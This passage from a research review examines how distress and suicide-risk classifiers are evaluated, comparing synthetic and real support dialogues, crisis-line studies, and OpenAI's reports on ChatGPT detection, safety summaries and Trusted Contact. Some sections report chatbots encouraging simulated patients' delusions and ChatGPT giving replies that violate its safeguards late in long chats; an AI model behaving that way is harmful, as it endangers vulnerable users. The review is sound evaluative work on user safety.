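| AnnoMI | People performing demonstrations | 0.407 | 28% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, seeker rewritten by a model | 0.335 | 57% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | One model writing both sides from a plan | 0.211 | 78% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | One model, from published case reports | 0.508 | 48% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
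| SimPsyDial | Two models, from real posts | 0.330 | 84% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | Several models in a chain | 0.220 | 88% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Zero-shot | One model writing both sides | 0.242 | 61% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent | Two models | 0.121 | 20% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Baseline, one model | As Zero-shot, no set topic or length | 0.135 | 48% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Baseline, two models | As Dual Agent, no set topic or length | 0.064 | 7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

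All eight synthetic corpora differ from ESConv in the shape of their average distress curve and have weaker emotion coupling. All except CACTUS and PsychEval also have weaker strategy coupling. So in synthetic chats, what the supporter does generally has less bearing on how the seeker feels next.

Many of the other differences follow from the instructions. PsychEval's prompt specifies a seeker with uneven emotions and some resistance, and its change rate is higher than ESConv's. The Zero-shot prompt includes instructions to explore the problem until message 60 and then wrap up, and improvement in those chats comes mostly near the end. A classifier that reads whole conversations could learn this timing and treat late messages as less distressed regardless of their content, a problem that reading one message at a time would avoid.

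A test of a classifier on synthetic seekers would use an unrealistic mix of messages. The most common labels for synthetic seekers are self-doubt (14%), fear (10%) and anxiety (8%), while for ESConv seekers they are neutral (17%), gratitude (10%) and hope (8%). The test would therefore include relatively few of the flat or polite messages that the classifier has to leave unflagged.

### What the comparison with ESConv can show

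ESConv, the only collection of unstaged human conversations in the study, consists of peer support between crowdworkers. Most of the other collections imitate professional counselling. Some differences may therefore come from the kind of help offered rather than from who wrote the text.

AnnoMI shows how large that effect could be. People performed its conversations to demonstrate motivational interviewing, a method for helping clients change habits such as drug use. Yet the shape of its distress curve differs more from ESConv's than do the curves of seven of the eight synthetic corpora. Its strategy coupling is also lower than in four of the synthetic corpora. A difference from ESConv alone is therefore poor evidence that a conversation is artificial.

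High coupling does not prove realism either. PsyDial has about as much emotion coupling as ESConv, but GPT-4o could see the whole conversation, including the counsellors' later replies, when it wrote the seekers' messages. A single model wrote both sides of CACTUS from a plan, so it could make them fit together without either side responding to the other.

The emotion labels are another source of error. The three language models that Gong and colleagues compared agreed on positive, neutral or negative for 79% to 88% of messages, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.68. Mislabeling inflates the change rate. For example, if a seeker is negative throughout 11 messages and the model mislabels one in the middle, the change rate rises from 0 to 0.2.

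The researchers checked agreement only on ESConv. If synthetic seekers state their feelings more plainly, models may label them more consistently, which would make ESConv look more changeable by comparison than it is. The coupling result is harder to explain this way. Random errors would normally weaken the coupling in ESConv, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

### Changing the prompt

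Gong and colleagues tested whether better instructions would fix these problems. They had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a revised prompt for each problem. One revision told the model that seekers should not recover just because the chat was ending. Another told it to make the seeker's next emotion depend on the supporter's last message.

The overall arc improved. Recovery started 38% of the way through conversations instead of 26%, closer to ESConv's 56%, and the share of positive endings rose from 53% to 58%. Emotion coupling rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, compared with 0.019 in ESConv. Strategy coupling rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, closing about a fifth of the gap with ESConv, but with so few conversations this increase may be due to chance.

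The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of them closed as much as 15% of the gap in either kind of coupling. Improvements in the overall arc were also less consistent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, recovery onset was initially close to ESConv's, at 59%, but the revised prompt moved it further away, to 43%.

These results make it unlikely that the lack of responsiveness is just a fault of old models. But every conversation in the experiment came from one model writing both sides in a single pass, so a different method, such as training a model on real seekers' replies, might do better.

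### Real crisis chats in EMPATH

*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, compared 2,478 real Crisis Text Line conversations with ones generated by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The real conversations were about grief, with people who had identified themselves as Black or African American.

The real seekers moved out of negative emotions more readily than the synthetic seekers. After a negative message, the real seekers' next message was also negative 84.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the synthetic seekers. The real seekers went straight from negative to positive 14.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the synthetic seekers.

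The course of distress also varied more across real conversations. The researchers sorted all the conversations into five types of distress curve, such as early resolution and late recovery, and each type made up 19% to 22% of the real ones. When two models talked to each other, 64% of the conversations fell into a single type, in which distress stayed high to the end. This was partly because of how the researchers ended those chats.

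The small difference in persistence may come from the labelling. A language model labelled each message using the five messages before it in real chats and the ten before it in synthetic ones. In a preliminary comparison on the real chats, persistence of negative emotion was 68% when the model labelled each message alone and 85% when it also used the context. Doubling the context for synthetic chats could therefore account for some or all of the five-point gap. The topics also differed, since the synthetic chats covered problems such as academic stress as well as grief.

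The labels were rough. Crisis Text Line's data could not leave a secure computer, so the researchers labeled the messages with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that could run there. When given context, it chose the same emotion as human annotators, from 37 options, for only 30% of 493 messages. Without context, it agreed with them on whether a message was positive, negative or neutral 84% of the time.

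The researchers' method also gave some emotions the wrong sentiment. They took each emotion's sentiment from a dictionary of word ratings, which rates "longing" and "self" as pleasant. As a result, a message about longing for a dead parent would count as positive. So would an expression of self-doubt, because "self" was the label for both self-doubt and self-awareness. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, the team gave self-doubt its own label.

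Gong and colleagues also report dialect errors. One seeker wrote in African American English about feeling alone, hiding it from the children, and being understood only by a son. The model labelled the message "hopeful" because it mentioned understanding. The researchers consider such cases too rare to change the overall patterns, since dense dialect features were uncommon in the data. Still, a classifier that made this mistake would have missed this seeker's distress.

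The crisis chats also suggest that synthetic supporters' tendency to say little about themselves may not be a failure of imitation. Crisis Text Line's volunteers talk about themselves in only 0.6% of their turns, compared with at most 2.5% for synthetic supporters and 12% for supporters in ESConv. The volunteers also rely heavily on reassurance and questions, which together make up 62% of their turns. The two most common strategies account for 59% to 94% of turns in the synthetic corpora and 44% in ESConv. On both measures, some synthetic supporters are closer to real crisis volunteers than ESConv's supporters are.

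### Therapy sessions in RealCBT

In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured emotion with a dictionary instead of model-assigned labels. They transcribed 76 videos of cognitive behavioural therapy from public sites such as YouTube to create RealCBT, and compared 58 of the transcripts with CACTUS conversations about similar problems. The dictionary scored each word for how pleasant, how intense and how much in control it sounds. They averaged these scores over ten words at a time to track each speaker's emotion through the session. This method is consistent, but it cannot detect sarcasm or identify whose feeling is being described.

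Real sessions varied more in emotional intensity than synthetic ones, and real therapists varied more in both intensity and pleasantness. The difference was much less clear for clients, whose distress a classifier would need to detect, although the abstract reports greater emotional variability in real sessions generally. Real clients varied more in intensity in six of ten comparisons, with hardly any reliable difference in how much their pleasantness varied. Synthetic clients differed most clearly in how fast they returned to their usual level of pleasantness after a change, which was faster than for real clients in all ten comparisons. A classifier tuned on synthetic clients might therefore underestimate how long distress lasts.

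Wang and colleagues also emphasize that the emotional arcs of real and synthetic clients were almost uncorrelated, at 0.014 for pleasantness. But the correlation between pairs of real clients was just as low, at 0.015, so a perfect imitation would have produced the same result. The correlation between pairs of synthetic clients, 0.215, is more informative. Synthetic clients resembled one another more than real clients did, which agrees with the narrower range of distress curves in the other two studies.

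Therapists seldom publish sessions with actual patients, so some of the RealCBT videos may be demonstrations, like those in AnnoMI. The researchers judged the videos credible from details such as the number of views and who owned the channel.

### Simulated patients as test cases

By contrast, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) argues that trials with simulated patients should be the main way to evaluate mental-health chatbots. Some of its simulated patients got worse after poor care or became trapped in delusions that the chatbot encouraged, and the paper cites this as confirmation that the simulations can detect harm.

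Simulations are useful for finding failures. A chatbot that encourages a simulated patient's delusion has done something dangerous, even though the patient is artificial. Similarly, a classifier that misses a clear statement of suicidal intent needs fixing, whoever wrote the statement. But the number of failures in a simulation depends on which patients the developers chose to simulate, so it can't show how often real users would encounter them. Passing the test is even weaker evidence of how a system would perform with real users, because the model simulating the patients may never have produced the kind of message that real people send.

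More realistic simulations may narrow this gap. *SimAI* (2026) describes a simulated patient built on a network of linked thoughts, emotions and behaviours. In interviews by 30 mental-health professionals and trainees, it received higher average authenticity ratings than the comparison simulators. However, a simulator can be more convincing than others without matching a real patient, and interviewers may not notice every difference that matters. For instance, strategy coupling differs between ESConv and PsyChain by only about 0.035 bits, which no one could detect from a single conversation.

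## Studies of real crisis-line chats

Research teams have tested distress classifiers on real chats from crisis services including Sahar in Israel, krisenchat in Germany and SafeUT in the western United States. The classifiers were fairly good at recognising that a user had talked about suicide, but much worse at judging how urgent the danger was. All the studies used archived chats, so no counsellor saw a classifier's output while talking to a user.

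### Recognising stated suicidal thoughts

Sahar's volunteers give anonymous support by text and label the main topics of each chat as it happens. *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning* (Grimland, Benatov et al., 2024) used about 17,600 of these chats from 2017 to 2021. The reference label was the volunteer's judgement of whether the seeker had expressed thoughts of suicide. Volunteers judged that seekers had done so in 3,097 chats, or about 18%.

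Their classifier, SR-BERT, has two layers. The first converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning, and the second processes the messages in order, so it can use a question to interpret the answer that follows. The researchers also compiled a lexicon of phrases that express 20 factors from theories of suicide, such as hopelessness and the feeling of not belonging. Before training SR-BERT on the volunteers' labels, they trained it to predict how often phrases for a few of these factors appeared in a chat.

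SR-BERT found 78.3% of the suicidal chats, and 68.9% of the chats it flagged were suicidal (its positive predictive value, or PPV). In 1,000 chats with Sahar's usual share of suicidal chats, it would find 138 of the 176 suicidal chats, miss 38 and raise 62 false alarms. Without the lexicon training, it found 72.9% at almost the same PPV. A simpler model that used only the phrase counts found 55.1%, so the phrases are only part of what makes these chats recognisable.

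The researchers tested SR-BERT on a random 15% of the labelled chats, so suicidal chats were about as common in the test as in Sahar's records. Synthetic tests can't provide this realistic proportion, because their developers decide how many messages are crises. Sahar could expect about two in three alerts to match its volunteers' judgement, at least on finished chats.

Results from SafeUT were somewhat worse. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* covers 5,992 chats from 2020 and 2021, which SafeUT's counsellors, mostly clinical social workers, had graded for suicide risk. The researchers counted moderate risk, high risk and emergency referrals together as "higher risk", which made up about 15% of chats. Their neural network had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 93% and a PPV of 60%.

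*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* also reports on a much simpler model that used only single words and pairs of words. Its AUC was 0.88, barely below the neural network's 0.90, but its sensitivity was only 40% and its PPV was 76%. Because the two models ranked chats almost equally well, much of the gap in sensitivity is probably due to their different classification thresholds.

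The study that best separated suicidal chats from others used sessions from krisenchat. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) covers 1,348 sessions with users aged 14 to 25. Three trained raters graded each session on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical scale, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The published figures imply that the classifier recognised all of the non-suicidal sessions in the test and labelled only about four of 280 suicidal ones as non-suicidal.

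This test was easier than classifying chats in a working service. The researchers left out sessions that were too short to assess or broke off early. They checked the non-suicidal sessions by hand and replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. Both steps made the labels more reliable but removed many of the chats a classifier would be most likely to get wrong.

### Judging urgency

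The krisenchat classifier also had to separate two levels of suicidality. The lower level covered a wish to be dead and general thoughts of ending one's life. The higher level, "advanced suicidal engagement", covered thoughts of a specific method, an intention to act, preparations and attempts. Sensitivity was 65% for the lower level and 72% for the higher one. In about 84 of its roughly 88 test errors, the classifier confused one level with the other.

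*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tests urgency more strictly, using 3,309 Sahar chats from 2019 to 2023, all with seekers at some risk of suicide. In 312 of them, the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had judged that the seeker might attempt suicide within hours or days, and had involved the police or Israel's online child protection bureau during the chat. The researchers counted phrases from an expanded lexicon and used logistic regression to separate these chats from the other 2,997.

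The model found only 49.2% of the imminent chats, with a PPV of 46.7% and an AUC of 0.688. It was a simple model based on phrase counts, which lose much of what shows urgency. For example, they may not distinguish a plan for tonight from one the seeker gave up last year. A model that processes whole sentences might do better.

Even the PPV of 46.7% may be too high. With 312 imminent chats among 3,309, the sensitivity and PPV imply a specificity of about 94%, and a classifier with that sensitivity and specificity would normally have an AUC well above 0.8. The researchers repeated imminent chats in the training data to make up for their rarity. If the test data also contained repeated chats, the PPV would be lower on Sahar's actual mix of chats. It would be lower still in a live service, where a classifier would first have to find the suicidal chats among all the others.

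Levi-Belz and colleagues also found that several familiar signs of distress were less common in the imminent chats, including depressive symptoms (odds ratio 0.81), emotional pain (0.87) and the feeling of being a burden (0.88). Phrases about a specific plan and intent were the strongest marker of imminent risk (1.77). The researchers suggest that people with long-standing suicidal thoughts describe their suffering at length, while people in immediate danger write about what they are doing or about to do.

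If this is right, a severity score based on depressed language could put some of the most urgent chats near the back of a queue. Researchers would be unlikely to discover this from synthetic chats, because a model asked to write messages from someone at "imminent risk" would probably make them sound more despairing.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) tested how a general language model graded risk in 100 krisenchat transcripts without any training on the service's labels. Four experts rated each transcript on the 16 items of the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, which include hopelessness, bereavement, psychosis and a suicide plan. The total score places a person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. The researchers then had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, rate the same transcripts with several styles of prompt.

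The detailed results are in the appendix to an earlier version, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*. All the seekers were female and aged at least 14, with 25 at each risk level. Mixtral did best when prompted to reason step by step, but its sensitivity was only 0.44 for high risk and 0.41 for very high risk, so it placed about 15 of the 25 seekers at very high risk in a lower category. Choosing among the four levels at random would give a sensitivity of 0.25.

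With step-by-step reasoning, Mixtral reported hopelessness in 77% of the transcripts in which the experts found none. It recognised at most 34% of suicide plans under any style of prompt, even though the experts agreed perfectly about which transcripts contained one. This is surprising because a plan seems easier to recognise than a mood. One possible reason is that the system used retrieval, in which software selects passages for the model to read, so some of the plans may never have reached Mixtral.

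Current models are far more capable than Mixtral and would probably do better on the same transcripts. The test is still a useful warning for services that run small models on their own equipment to keep chats private. Such a model may recognise suicidal thoughts well (Mixtral's sensitivity was as high as 0.70) but grade them badly.

The table brings together the results for the three services.

| Service | What the classifier had to recognise | Share of chats | Sensitivity | PPV |
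|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahar | Any suicidal thoughts | 18% | 78% | 69% |
| SafeUT | Moderate risk or higher | 15% | 62% | 60% |
| krisenchat | Suicidal thoughts without a method or intent | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| krisenchat | A specific method, intent or attempt | 33% | 72% | 69% |
| krisenchat, with Mixtral | High risk, one of four levels | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Sahar | Imminent risk among suicidal chats | 9% | 49% | 47% |

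The krisenchat shares are artificial because Thomas's team repeated the rarer kinds of session in the test until all three kinds were equally common. Advanced cases are presumably much rarer in krisenchat's ordinary traffic, so a higher proportion of the alerts for them would be false.

### Errors in the reference labels

Some of the classifiers' errors may be errors by the people who labelled the chats. To check this, the SafeUT researchers had four reviewers reread every test chat on which the neural network and the counsellor disagreed.

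The network labelled 33 chats higher risk when the counsellor had labelled them lower risk. Of these "false positives", 20 (60.6%) contained some discussion of suicidality. That alone doesn't show that the counsellors were wrong, because SafeUT asks them to grade the whole conversation, and a seeker can mention suicidal thoughts and still be at low risk. Three-quarters of the chats that the network wrongly labelled lower risk also mentioned suicidality.

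The reviewers' verdicts are stronger evidence, but the paper reports them inconsistently. According to its table, the reviewers judged 13 of the 33 false positives to be higher risk. According to the text, they judged only 40% to be lower risk, which would leave about 20 at higher risk. The reviewers also judged 15 of the 32 false negatives to be lower risk, as the network had.

The test set had about 600 chats. Counsellors had labelled about 88 of them higher risk, and the network found 56 of those, a sensitivity of 64%. If the reviewers' verdicts were all correct, its sensitivity would rise to about 80%, whichever count of false positives is right.

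However, the review could only improve the score. The reviewers read only the chats on which the network and the counsellor disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both had made. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the chats on which the network and the counsellor agreed. The counsellors could also sometimes see a seeker's earlier contacts with SafeUT, so a counsellor who disagreed with both the network and the reviewers may have had more information.

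In a check that wasn't limited to errors, three psychologists who co-wrote the 2024 Sahar study reread 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels. Kappa between the psychologists' and volunteers' labels was 0.731, which corresponds to disagreement on roughly 70 chats. Grimland and colleagues point out that a volunteer in a live chat may get a better sense of the seeker than a psychologist who reads the transcript later.

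It is less clear how well the psychologists and volunteers agreed about imminent risk. Levi-Belz and colleagues report the same kappa as the 2024 study, 0.731 for 600 chats, but they describe a choice between three categories (non-suicidal, general risk and imminent risk) rather than two. The two choices are unlikely to have produced the same kappa, and neither study gives a separate figure for imminent-risk chats.

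Experts also agree least about which seekers are at high risk, where services most need agreement. The four raters of the krisenchat transcripts had an agreement of 0.92 on which seekers were at low risk, but only 0.60 on which were at high risk (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two raters). If a classifier were trained on one rater's "high risk" labels, its labels would therefore often differ from another rater's, even if it copied the first rater perfectly.

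### Circular reference labels

In most of these studies, the reference label and the classifier's evidence come from the same words. A seeker writes about wanting to die, a volunteer marks the chat as suicidal because of that message, and the classifier is scored as correct when it recognises the same message. In *Explainable AI for Suicide Risk Detection*, a later analysis of Sahar's chats by age and gender, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) state that risk was "defined by explicit suicidal ideation".

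This circularity is harmless if a service only wants to find chats that mention suicide. A busy volunteer can overlook such a message or forget to record it. But it matters when researchers describe the result as predicting who is at risk, because the label leaves out anyone who hides suicidal thoughts.

Suppose that among 1,000 seekers at Sahar, 176 mention being suicidal and another 40 are suicidal but never mention it. If SR-BERT finds 138 of the 176 and none of the 40, its true sensitivity is 138 out of 216, or 64%, but the study would report 78% because it would count the 40 hidden cases as correct negatives. If SR-BERT flagged some of the 40 from their tone, the study would count those detections as false alarms.

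The lexicon is another source of circularity. Its category for a history of suicide attempts includes the phrases "kill myself" and "commit suicide", so it also picks up seekers who write about wanting to do so now. Grimland and colleagues report that this category was one of the strongest markers of suicide risk, with an odds ratio of 1.72, but some of that association arises because the phrases themselves can express suicidal intent. Their finding on hopelessness (odds ratio 2.08) is less affected by this problem, because phrases such as "no hope" don't mention suicide.

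In the study of imminent risk, the circularity comes from Sahar's procedures. When a seeker reveals a specific plan and intent, volunteers typically consult the supervisor, who may agree to involve the police. The study classified a chat as "imminent" if the police were involved. Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the importance of plans and intent. They note that suicidal thoughts without a plan were also associated with imminent risk, although they don't routinely lead to a rescue. The procedure is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results.

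The study's conclusion that such models can identify imminent risk "even when explicit suicidal intent is not disclosed" goes further than the data. The study compared general risk with imminent risk, and Sahar defined general risk by the label "suicidal ideation", so there was no group of seekers whose suicidal thoughts remained hidden.

*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a 2026 commentary on this research, also criticises many studies for combining suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour under one label, although a service might respond to them quite differently. SafeUT's "higher risk" group, for example, ranges from moderate concern to the dispatch of an ambulance.

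### Jokes and disclosures in private messages

People usually contact a crisis line for help, so a message there about wanting to die is probably serious. That is less true of messages between friends. In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) studied private Instagram messages donated for research by 151 Americans aged 13 to 21. The messages included 2,019 stretches of conversation that mentioned self-harm or suicide. An earlier team had sorted these into disclosures about oneself, talk about someone else, and jokes or exaggeration, such as complaining that homework is deadly.

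DistilBERT recognised whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers removed the obvious keywords, so the higher score depended a good deal on explicit words. The model sorted messages into the three categories with 89% accuracy when it read single messages and 91% when it could also read the surrounding 15 to 20 messages.

Context helped most with talk about other people. Sensitivity for disclosures about oneself rose only from 73% to 79%, so the model still misread about a fifth of them. The most common and most dangerous error was mistaking a genuine disclosure for a joke. This accounted for 39 of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues break down by type, while 15 were jokes mistaken for disclosures.

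Problems with the data make these figures uncertain. The text gives 1,262 disclosures and 498 exaggerations, but a table reverses the two numbers. The researchers also doubled the dataset by adding reworded copies. A fifth of the enlarged dataset would be about 820 conversations, and 83 errors is about what 90% accuracy on that many would produce. The test may therefore have included reworded versions of training conversations, which would make it too easy.

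Even so, the donated messages show a problem that is hard to see in crisis-line archives, which contain few jokes about death. A classifier trained on those archives may flag too many such jokes elsewhere, while one trained on teenagers' everyday messages may learn that talk of death is usually a joke and miss serious statements. A general chatbot would have to handle both jokes and serious statements from the same users.

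### Whole chats and live prediction

The main accuracy figures in the crisis-line studies come from classifiers that read the whole chat. A classifier meant to alert a counsellor has to work during the chat, often near its beginning.

By the end of a chat, the counsellor has usually done much of the detection. A counsellor who suspects danger asks about suicidal thoughts and plans, and the seeker answers. The neural network in the SafeUT study was trained on messages from both sides, so it could learn from the counsellor's questions as well as the seeker's words. An alert that depends on those questions would come too late to help that counsellor, but it might still help a supervisor watching many chats at once.

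Sahar's researchers also examined earlier stages of chats. In the study of imminent risk, phrases about a plan and intent already had an odds ratio of 1.56 a quarter of the way through, against 1.77 for the whole chat. Cognitive rigidity, or difficulty seeing alternatives, was a clear marker by the middle. Levi-Belz and colleagues conclude that volunteers should stay alert throughout, which seems sensible. But an odds ratio shows only that phrases and labels are associated at that stage, not how many imminent cases the model would have caught by then or how many false alarms it would have raised.

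The researchers also measured time as a percentage of the finished chat, but nobody knows how long a chat will last while it is in progress. A quarter of the way through is about nine minutes into the study's average chat, which lasted 37 minutes, but two minutes into a chat that the seeker ends after eight. A more useful test would report sensitivity and false alarms at fixed points, such as after the first message and after five minutes.

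Checking a chat repeatedly can also increase the share of chats that produce a false alarm. Suppose a classifier checks each chat five times and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the same chats trigger it every time, 5% of non-suicidal chats will produce a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real figure is probably in between, but a study that scores each chat only once, at the end, can't measure it.

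The SafeUT researchers plotted how their network's estimate changed from message to message in three chats. The estimate rose sharply when one seeker wrote about wanting to die, and it also changed when a distressed seeker stopped replying. The curves look plausible, but the researchers chose these chats to illustrate one correct alert, one false alarm and one miss, so the curves don't measure how well the network would work in live chats.

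Thomas's team left out short chats, which also favours whole-chat classification. Someone who writes two messages and disappears may be in more danger than someone who talks for an hour, but leaves a classifier very little text. The three groups of krisenchat sessions also differed in word count. A classifier could use that difference on finished sessions, but a chat's final length is unavailable to a live system.

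For now, the whole-chat results mostly support using classifiers to review chats after they end. A service could run a classifier over the previous day's chats to find those in which the seeker mentioned suicide but the counsellor recorded no risk. Speed matters less for this use, and the SafeUT review suggests that such omissions occur.

### Other services and later outcomes

None of the crisis-line studies tested its classifier on chats from another service. SR-BERT was trained and tested on Hebrew chats with Sahar's volunteers from the same years. The krisenchat classifier and the Mixtral test used sessions from the same five months in Germany. Other services have different users, languages and rules about when to ask about suicide, so accuracy could fall at any of them.

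Grimland, Liberman and colleagues found that loneliness predicted suicidal thoughts only among Sahar help-seekers aged 41 and over, while past attempts were the strongest predictor among adolescents. A classifier that had learned from older adults' chats to rely on loneliness might work poorly at krisenchat, where no users are over 25.

The studies also didn't follow seekers after the chat. Nobody knows how many of the 312 people whom Sahar's staff considered to be in imminent danger would have attempted suicide without intervention by the police or child protection, or how many of the other 2,997 later made an attempt. If the model flagged a chat with one of those 2,997 and that person attempted suicide that night, the study would still have counted the flag as a false alarm.

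Follow-up would be difficult because Sahar's service is anonymous. Researchers could ask seekers for permission to contact them or to link the chat to hospital records, but both would require identifying details. Some of the people at greatest risk would probably refuse, and others might not start the chat.

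## What companies report about detection in their chatbots

Crisis services have let researchers study thousands of chats at a time. General chatbots handle far more conversations, and ChatGPT alone had over 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Outsiders have little access to those conversations, so most public information about how chatbots detect distress comes from the companies.

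Company reports tend not to distinguish between how common distress is among users, how accurately the software detects it, and how well the chatbot replies. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others. A chatbot might reply well to every user it recognises as suicidal and still fail to recognise half of the users who are suicidal. Companies have published many scores for replies and a few estimates of how common distress is, but almost nothing about how accurate their detectors are.

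### Detection inside and outside the reply

A chatbot's language model can respond to distress in its replies, for instance by including a helpline number. Many companies also run a separate classifier that scans the conversation and triggers an action outside the reply. For example, Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the helpline banner in Claude comes from a separate detection system.

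A model can catch what a classifier misses, as the chatbot Ash usually did in the audit by Stamatis and colleagues. A missed flag may therefore do little harm if it would only have produced a helpline number, but it matters much more if the flag is the only way to alert another person.

*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several kinds of failure, including one in the classifiers that ChatGPT uses to block replies that go against its safety training. Some content had got through, usually "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. This failure concerns content that ChatGPT should have blocked, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's software overlooked distressed users.

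OpenAI also reported that safeguards could weaken in long chats. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give a reply that violates its safeguards many messages later. The reply fails in this case, not the detection, because the model recognised the intent at the start. ChatGPT might also fail to detect danger at all, for example in a cheerful message from someone who has gone two nights without sleep and feels invincible.

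The following month, OpenAI began routing some chats with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which work through a problem before they answer. The company told users that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. A false alarm does little harm here, perhaps slowing the answer, so routing can be worthwhile even if PPV is low.

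### How common distress is on ChatGPT

OpenAI published these estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
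| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

If the same shares applied to 900 million users, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because a user can show more than one kind of sign.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still used the October 2025 data to estimate that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm. The actual number is probably higher, since the 0.15% figure excludes users who only hint at suicidal thoughts or have no plan. Ordinary distress is presumably far more common still, judging by the RAND survey of young Americans.

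OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare conversations, and that its figures "may change materially". It adds in a footnote that finding a useful share of unsafe conversations requires tolerating some false positives, as in testing for a rare disease.

The same problem affects the prevalence estimates, because they depend on software that makes both kinds of error. Suppose a detector flags 1,500 of every million users, or 0.15%. The invented figures in each row below would produce that result.

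| True cases per million | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 600 | 150 | 900 | 80% | 40% |
| 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 | 80% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 1,350 | 1,650 | 150 | 45% | 90% |

The true share could therefore be half or twice the reported one. OpenAI may have corrected for these errors, for example by having people check a sample, but its post doesn't mention doing so. Anyone who uses 0.15% as a base rate is relying on a detector of unknown accuracy.

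If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the detector's specificity must be about 99.85% or higher. But any detector that rarely flags anyone has very high specificity, and its PPV (the share of flags that are correct) could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### Safety summaries

A request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. Suppose a user writes on Monday that life isn't worth living, then opens a new chat on Thursday to ask how to find another home for their dog. A system that checks only Thursday's chat will find nothing concerning in it.

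*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. If a later chat raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take a relevant note into account. It might then try to calm the situation, withhold certain details or suggest something safer. Mental-health experts advised on when to create the notes and how long ChatGPT should consider them.

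Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. These scores cover only the summaries the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one about a user in danger. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or software gave the ratings.

The average factuality score of 4.34 doesn't show how serious the errors are. Most notes could contain a minor slip, or about five in six could be perfect while one in six gets the lowest possible score. The second case would be much more worrying, because a false note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in several later chats.

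OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single chats about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were spread across separate chats, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's post doesn't give the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. All the tests used conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations.

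The company also compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This suggests that the summaries rarely make everyday chats worse, but an average over ordinary chats could easily hide a few people whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as at risk.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that can alert someone outside the conversation. The steps below come from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

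1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests how to begin.
4. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
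5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message. It explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in, but it includes no chat details.

The original announcement referred to self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide. OpenAI may have narrowed the feature or only changed the wording.

Human review protects contacts from some false alarms, but users see the notice in step 3 before anyone has checked the flag. Telling users is fairer than contacting a friend without their knowledge, though some who get the notice by mistake may become more guarded with ChatGPT. The sample message to contacts includes a caveat that the system may have misread the conversation.

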